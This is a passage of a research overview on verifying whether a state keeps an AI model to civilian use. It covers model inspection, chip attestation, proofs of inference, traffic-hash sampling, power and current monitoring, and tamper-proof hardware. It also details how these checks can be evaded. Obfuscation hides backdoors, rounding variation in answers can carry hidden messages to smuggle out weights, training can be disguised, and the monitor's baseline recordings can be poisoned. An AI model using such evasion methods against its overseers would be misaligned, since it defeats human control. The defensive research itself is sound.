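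Such a proof would have to include the random numbers, because in the theorem's second part the dishonest developer changes nothing else. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the inspector could supply these numbers, the developer could prove that it drew them fairly, or several computers could generate them jointly, in which case only one would need to be honest. They add that producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. That would be a serious obstacle for a leading model. The approach also works best when both sides agree in advance on the training program, and is much harder to apply when the developer's expertise lies in designing that program, as it does at any leading AI company.

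Even with a valid proof, B would still have to judge what the data had taught the model. A random sample would probably miss rare documents. If one document in a million described weapons, a sample of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of including any. Software could search the whole collection, but it would miss some dangerous documents and flag some harmless ones. Proof that A applied a filter also doesn't show that the filter worked. Casper and colleagues note that one version of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss. They also cite evidence that models can infer general knowledge from separate pieces of information in their training data. It is still unknown whether dangerous abilities can arise this way from data that has passed a filter.

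Even if B could be sure that the model had learned nothing military, this would apply only to the version it inspected. A's army could fine-tune a copy afterwards, or connect the unchanged model to a search engine. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search for technical answers better than novices do, so a model that knows nothing about a subject may also be worse at researching it. To their knowledge, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

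B would therefore need a new proof after every update. It would also need evidence that A was running the certified version, which has to come from checks on the data centre.

### What a full inspection gives away

A risks losing more as B gets more access. Handing over the weights gives B the model itself, and Kalavasis and colleagues warn that white-box access can also expose how a developer built the model and some of the data used to train it. That data could include patient records from A's hospitals. If A handed over the training data, B would have any such records directly.

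A could protect these secrets by obfuscating the model before B examined it. But obfuscation also keeps Kalavasis and colleagues' backdoors undetectable to someone with the weights, so stronger protection for A would give B less reason to trust its inspection. This is the detection and disclosure problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe, and better inspectors could not solve it in this form.

Encryption may offer a compromise, since some methods let a computer run a model on encrypted data. According to Casper and colleagues, existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights. The model that EdgeRunner adapted has about 20 billion.

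A more practical arrangement might resemble TrojAI's own tests. B would write its inspection software in advance, and a neutral operator would run it on A's model in a sealed room. Only agreed scores would leave the room, so B would not see the weights, and A would not see B's questions, which might reveal what B knows about weapons. Both sides would have to trust the operator and the equipment. Agreeing on which scores to release would also be difficult, because a single pass or fail would give B little to investigate if something looked wrong, while detailed results could reveal more about the model than A wanted to share.

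## Tests of methods for checking what a data centre runs

Suppose State B has examined a model and is satisfied with it. To check State A's promise of civilian use, B must still find every data centre that could be running another copy, determine what the chips in each one are doing, and learn who the work is for. Recent experiments mostly concern what the chips are doing, which is the part instruments can measure.

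### Finding the data centres

B could begin without A's help. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect states to track each other's investments in chips and power supply, and to use intelligence to check whether declarations are complete. In *Part III* of a series on AI chips with built-in controls, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose an international register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, so that a large missing consignment of chips would raise questions.

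Small sites are harder to find. Harack and colleagues cautiously assume that developers will be able to spread the training of a large model over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover those too. They add that the most powerful consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, but Aarne and Petrie think the register could probably leave such cards out. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could hide a data centre on the seabed, and whether heat, sound or images would reveal it.

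### Attestation by trusted chips

Once B knows where the chips are, it could ask each one for a signed statement of what it is running. Attestation works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip and publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
2. When the chip starts, it calculates a hash of each piece of software before running it. A hash is a short string that serves as a fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the software produces a different one.
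3. The software calculates a hash of the model's weights in the same way.
4. B sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number together with the hashes, so A cannot reuse an old statement.
5. B checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the model it examined.

If A's army had fine-tuned the model at all, the hash of the weights would not match. Some leading AI chips already have the necessary features, which Harack and colleagues describe as "confidential computing". These features let two parties run a calculation on private data and see only the result.

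The weakness is that A owns the chip and can take it apart. Aarne and Petrie warn that chipmakers usually design commercial security features to resist attackers much weaker than a state. B also has to trust the manufacturer, because nobody can check the whole structure of a leading chip without destroying it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture is enough against a highly capable adversary.

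Harack and colleagues estimate that it would take several years to add new features to AI chips and get enough of the new chips into use, possibly with help from companies such as Nvidia and Huawei. B would want such features because a signed list of software does not record everything the chip did. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that firmware that could monitor a chip's activity and authenticate its own readings does not yet exist.

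### Proving which model gave an answer

A cryptographic proof would let B check which weights produced an answer without trusting the chip. A would first publish a hash of the weights, which commits it to them. With each answer, A would supply a short proof that would be practically impossible to produce unless those weights had given that answer. Some kinds of proof also keep the weights secret.

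These proofs are very slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that producing them typically multiplies the computation by 1,000 or more. One system takes about 15 minutes per proof for models with up to 13 billion weights, so a machine running all day could prove about 96 answers.

Anchuri and colleagues reduced this to milliseconds by checking a small random part of the calculation. In a neural network, the value of each unit depends on units in the layer before it:

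a_j = φ(Σ w_ij a_i)

Here a_j is the value of unit j, a_i is the value of a unit that feeds into it, w_ij is the weight of the connection between them, and φ is a fixed function. The operator commits to all the values before the check begins. The inspector picks an output unit at random, asks for its value and those of the units feeding into it, and checks the equation using the correct weights. The inspector then picks one of the feeding units and repeats the check, continuing until reaching the original input.

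In experiments on an image classifier and the language model Llama-2-7B, this check always detected when a model was replaced with one that behaved very differently. It also detected the forgeries the researchers tried. But the guarantee covers only substantially different models, so a lightly fine-tuned military version might pass. The check also reveals some of the model's internal values, which A may want to keep secret.

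Even full proofs may have gaps. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which a "hollow" model could pass one kind of proof with little computation. A could also supply a valid proof with every declared answer while using the same chips for other work that it did not prove.

### Recording traffic and rerunning samples

Cankaya and colleagues propose to account for everything that enters or leaves a data centre. A device on every cable between the AI chips and the outside world would calculate the hash of each outgoing answer and send only the hash to B, while A would store the full text. B would later pick some hashes at random, and A would have to submit the matching requests and answers to a secure cluster, which would rerun the model and check that the result has the same hash. A could not rewrite its records afterwards, and B would never see the text.

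Neither state has to trust the other's electronics, because each monitors the other's part of the device through an optical splitter, a passive component that copies a light signal. The device also blocks several ways of sending secret messages. It overwrites optional fields in the data packets with random numbers that A and B generate jointly, and releases packets on a fixed schedule because the gaps between them could otherwise carry a code.

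B does not need to rerun everything. If A has falsely declared 1% of the work, a randomly chosen record has a 99% chance of being true. For 300 records, the chance of catching at least one false declaration is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The required number of samples barely depends on the size of the data centre, but it rises as the share of false records falls. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 samples would reveal the misreporting with 96% probability. The calculation assumes that A cannot influence which samples are chosen and that a rerun exposes every false record.

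Storing a data centre's answers would be affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 chips could produce 200 million tokens a second. Even in a very wasteful format, a year's answers would fit on about 45,000 hard drives costing €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. They expect developing a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Stock exchanges and military networks already use similar components, but the complete design still needs testing.

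The largest known leak is through the model's own answers. Tiny rounding differences can make a rerun differ slightly from the original, so the secure cluster has to tolerate some variation, and A could hide a message in it. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that A could hide about 0.1 bits per token this way. If A controlled all the answers from 200,000 chips running at full capacity, it could send out 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would close most of this leak, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published software for doing so in 2026.

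### Measuring power and current

A power meter could be a simpler way to detect hidden work, since every calculation uses energy. Kimpson and colleagues tested how much work a dishonest operator could hide from a perfect meter on an Nvidia A100 chip. The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies. It depends on the numbers in the calculation and on the number format, meaning how precisely the chip represents them. In simplified notation, the meter limits the number of hidden operations, H, to

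H ≤ ((r_high − r_low) × D + E) ÷ r_hidden

D is the number of declared operations, and r_high and r_low are the most and least energy each could plausibly use. E is the uncertainty about energy used for everything else, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could use. When the format of the declared work was known, Kimpson and colleagues measured 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per declared operation, and 0.51 picojoules for the hidden operations that used the least energy. The uncertainty about the declared operations could therefore mask the energy used by about 214 hidden operations for every 100 declared, although the chip would not always have time to run them.

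The next table takes that time limit into account. Each row adds to what B knew in the row above.

| What B knows besides the meter reading | Hidden work B cannot rule out, as a share of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|
| Number format of the declared work | 116% |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it | 34% |
| Any hidden work resembles one of two measured AI workloads | 7.1% |
| The chip was never cold during the measurement | 5.9% |

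The first figure exceeds 100% because hidden work can use a faster format than declared work. These are worst-case limits, but in a real test the researchers hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity. The limit in the second row also depends on B knowing the chip's clock speed, and nobody yet has a deployable way to observe that independently. If B doesn't know the clock speed, rerunning the work leaves the limit at about 100%. Even 5.9% could matter, because if it applied to a whole data centre, which nobody has shown, the work of 590 chips could be hidden among 10,000.

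Rapid changes in current reveal more about a chip's workload than total energy use does. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Their classifier distinguished between training AI models, running finished models and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models absent from its training data. Training is recognisable mainly because the chip draws current differently when it updates the model's weights.

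Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by between 28% and 69%. The original classifier missed some of the disguised training, so they added recordings of three disguises at a time to its training data and tested it on the remaining one. For three of the disguises, it caught at least 99% of the recordings. It caught between 48% and 88% for the fourth, which mixed a light form of fine-tuning with ordinary use of the model. Adding a rule to detect the weight update raised this to at least 98%. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, had used the chip's own sensors and averaged 98% across twenty disguises, with 43% in the hardest case. But A's software reads those sensors, so A could fake the readings.

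*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a different approach, which Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had proposed in 2024. Inspectors record a chip's supply current while it does permitted work, then raise an alarm when later readings look different, so they do not need to anticipate how A might disguise forbidden work. On one H200 running a small model, the monitor caught all 188 complete episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

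The monitor can fail without anyone noticing if A contaminates the original recordings. Kimpson added 18 short samples of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, and the monitor completely stopped detecting one hidden training run. It raised no extra false alarms, so an inspector would have seen nothing wrong. B would have to supervise the recordings, spread them over several days, and regularly test the monitor with training that B knew about.

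An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. If an army sends ordinary requests to the permitted model, the chip is doing permitted work, so there is nothing undeclared to detect. The probes also need physical access and probably a continuing presence on site. A might object to very sensitive probes because they might expose users' text. Gargiulo and Kulp cite researchers who reconstructed such text from physical signals in certain kinds of model.

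### Hardware that enforces rules

Some researchers want hardware that could prevent a violation as well as report it. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would put a second processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. The second processor could sign statements about the chip's work and block forbidden jobs. The rules would still apply even to a chip smuggled abroad.

FlexHEGs remain a proposal, and rival states would have to trust how the devices were made. Aarne and Petrie suggest cameras and foreign observers in the factories, and detailed testing of perhaps one finished device in 1,000. If saboteurs had compromised 1,000 devices, this sample would include at least one of them 63% of the time. But a single compromised device might be enough to extract a powerful model, and it would escape testing 99.9% of the time. Two rival blocs could instead each supply a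 processor for every device, and the device would lock if its two processors disagreed.

In principle, a flexHEG could enforce a civilian-only rule by locking the chip when someone used it for military purposes. Aarne and Petrie call this more speculative. They point out that a chip can hardly detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs. Military use would be even harder to detect if the chip were scheduling an army's lorries. Rules about recognisable data, such as a ban on using ordinary civilian chips to train models on particular kinds of dangerous biological data, are more promising.

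### True records of military work

Suppose A truthfully declares that its data centre runs model M. B reruns 300 random records, and all of them match. One is an army's schedule for moving ammunition, which matches because M did produce it. B could rerun every record and still find no violation, because rerunning records detects only false declarations, and A's declaration is true.

The other methods would give the same reassurance. A chip would attest that it was running M, a cryptographic proof would show that M had written the schedule, and the electrical current would be consistent with M running. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly don't address whether declared work complies with the rules, and Baker and colleagues also treat that as a separate task.

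For many rules, that separate task means testing the right files. For example, B could test M's hacking ability inside the secure cluster or search its training data for weapon designs. Baker and colleagues say their methods might cover a limit on models specialised for military purposes, which they suggest expressing as a restriction on data. A restriction to civilian use is harder to express this way, because an army and a supermarket can send the same request.

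### Ways to learn what the work is for

B could ask to read a sample of the requests. Suppose the data centre answers 10 million requests a day, 1,000 of them from an army. B would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one from the army, and might not recognise it. Nearly all the others would come from hospitals and freight firms. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy more directly than monitoring training runs.

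Software inside sealed hardware could read the requests instead. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both states would build and guard. State A would submit its stored records, with hashes to prove they were genuine, state B's classifier would examine them, and only the results would leave the building. This would expose much less about patients, but the results could be hard to use. If the classifier caught 90% of the army's 1,000 requests and wrongly flagged one civilian request in 1,000, it would raise about 10,900 alarms a day, of which 900 would be correct. Someone would have to investigate those alarms, and each request they read would reveal some of the information that the sealed building was meant to protect. The classifier might also miss military requests that look civilian, such as an army's lorry timetable.

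B would learn more about purpose from customer records than from the text of the requests. Ansari describes proposals for cloud companies to check customers' identities and keep records, as banks do. These checks are easier for a few large customers who rent chips for training than for the huge number of small requests, many of them automated, that a finished model receives. B could compare A's customer list with the hospitals' records, much as nuclear inspectors compare a state's accounts with shipping documents. But A would have to reveal which hospitals and companies depended on the data centre, which could help B choose targets in a war. Even with these checks, a contractor could pass the model's answers to the army.

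A staff member who set up an army's account would know what it was for. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to introduce, but say it is unclear how well they would work. That depends on how many people know of the violation and how loyal they are. The usefulness of interviews depends on how well those people can lie. Better lie detectors might help, but governments could also abuse them. An insider might disclose trade secrets along with a violation, so Baker and colleagues would keep reports narrow and confidential.

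B's intelligence services could intercept messages or recruit an official without A's permission. Such spying is probably B's best chance of discovering a secret arrangement between the data centre and the army, but A would have no control over what else B learned. Baker and colleagues note that other countries would find such evidence harder to verify. B might also keep the evidence secret to protect its source.

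### Designs for a complete system

Researchers have proposed combining methods because no single one is enough. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in chips, taps on the network, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. If fully developed, each layer could verify compliance with a rule on its own, so anyone breaking the rule would have to evade all six.

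The six layers protect a civilian-only promise less well than six independent layers would. If each independently had a 50% chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it only 1.6% of the time. But if A truthfully declares the model and says nothing about the army, the three technical layers may all miss the violation for the same reason. That would leave the three layers that depend on people, which would all miss it 12.5% of the time. The 50% is illustrative, because nobody has measured how well these layers would work against a state.

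The overall designs differ mainly in what an inspecting state would rely on.

| Design | What B would rely on | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Six layers that can each detect violations | Layers based on people need little preparation; states can probably circumvent the technical ones until research advances |
| Harack and colleagues | Confidential computing or network devices, with checks in a neutral data centre | Rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today, but would be after five years of serious effort |
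| Scher and Thiergart | Sensors, with either a classifier trained elsewhere or recordings of permitted work | Kimpson has tested the recordings on one chip |

Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy new network devices in as little as several months. Their five-year estimate covers the whole system, including the neutral data centre and hardware inspection, and assumes that governments want the system and pay for it.

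Ansari rated twenty methods for governing models in use and judged none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, even though fifteen rely on technology already in commercial service. These ratings are one researcher's judgement, but a second rater checked seven of the methods and gave the same rating for five.

Harack and colleagues' five-year estimate is for rules that software can apply to data, such as a limit on a model's abilities. It is not a forecast for civilian-only agreements. Under those, B would still need reliable information about the customer, which in this case would come from A.

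### Military systems that need no data centre

All these designs are weakest against small systems, such as EdgeRunner's laptop model. Baker and colleagues expect small deployments to fall within the sensors' margins of error, and whistleblowing to be unreliable when only a few people are involved.

They do mention one way to extend control to small uses, which is for a developer to keep a model's weights encrypted so that only monitored chips could decrypt them. An army could then not run a copy on a laptop, and every use would be on hardware that B could check. This would require closing the leak that Cankaya and colleagues found in models' answers. It would not help with open-weight models, or with copies A made before encryption began.

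Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of work, partly because armies do not want rivals examining their weapons. They suggest research into data centres built in shipping containers. Inspectors could check and seal a container before an army moved it to a secret location, where monitoring would continue. This might work for the servers in a field headquarters but not for a drone, which carries its own chip.

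Aarne and Petrie consider putting flexHEGs in drones, for example to show that a human must approve certain actions. If the devices only reported on the drone's behaviour, its owner could stop the reports at any time. Devices that enforced the rules would offer more assurance, but Aarne and Petrie leave open how to prevent an army from replacing them with unrestricted chips when a war begins.
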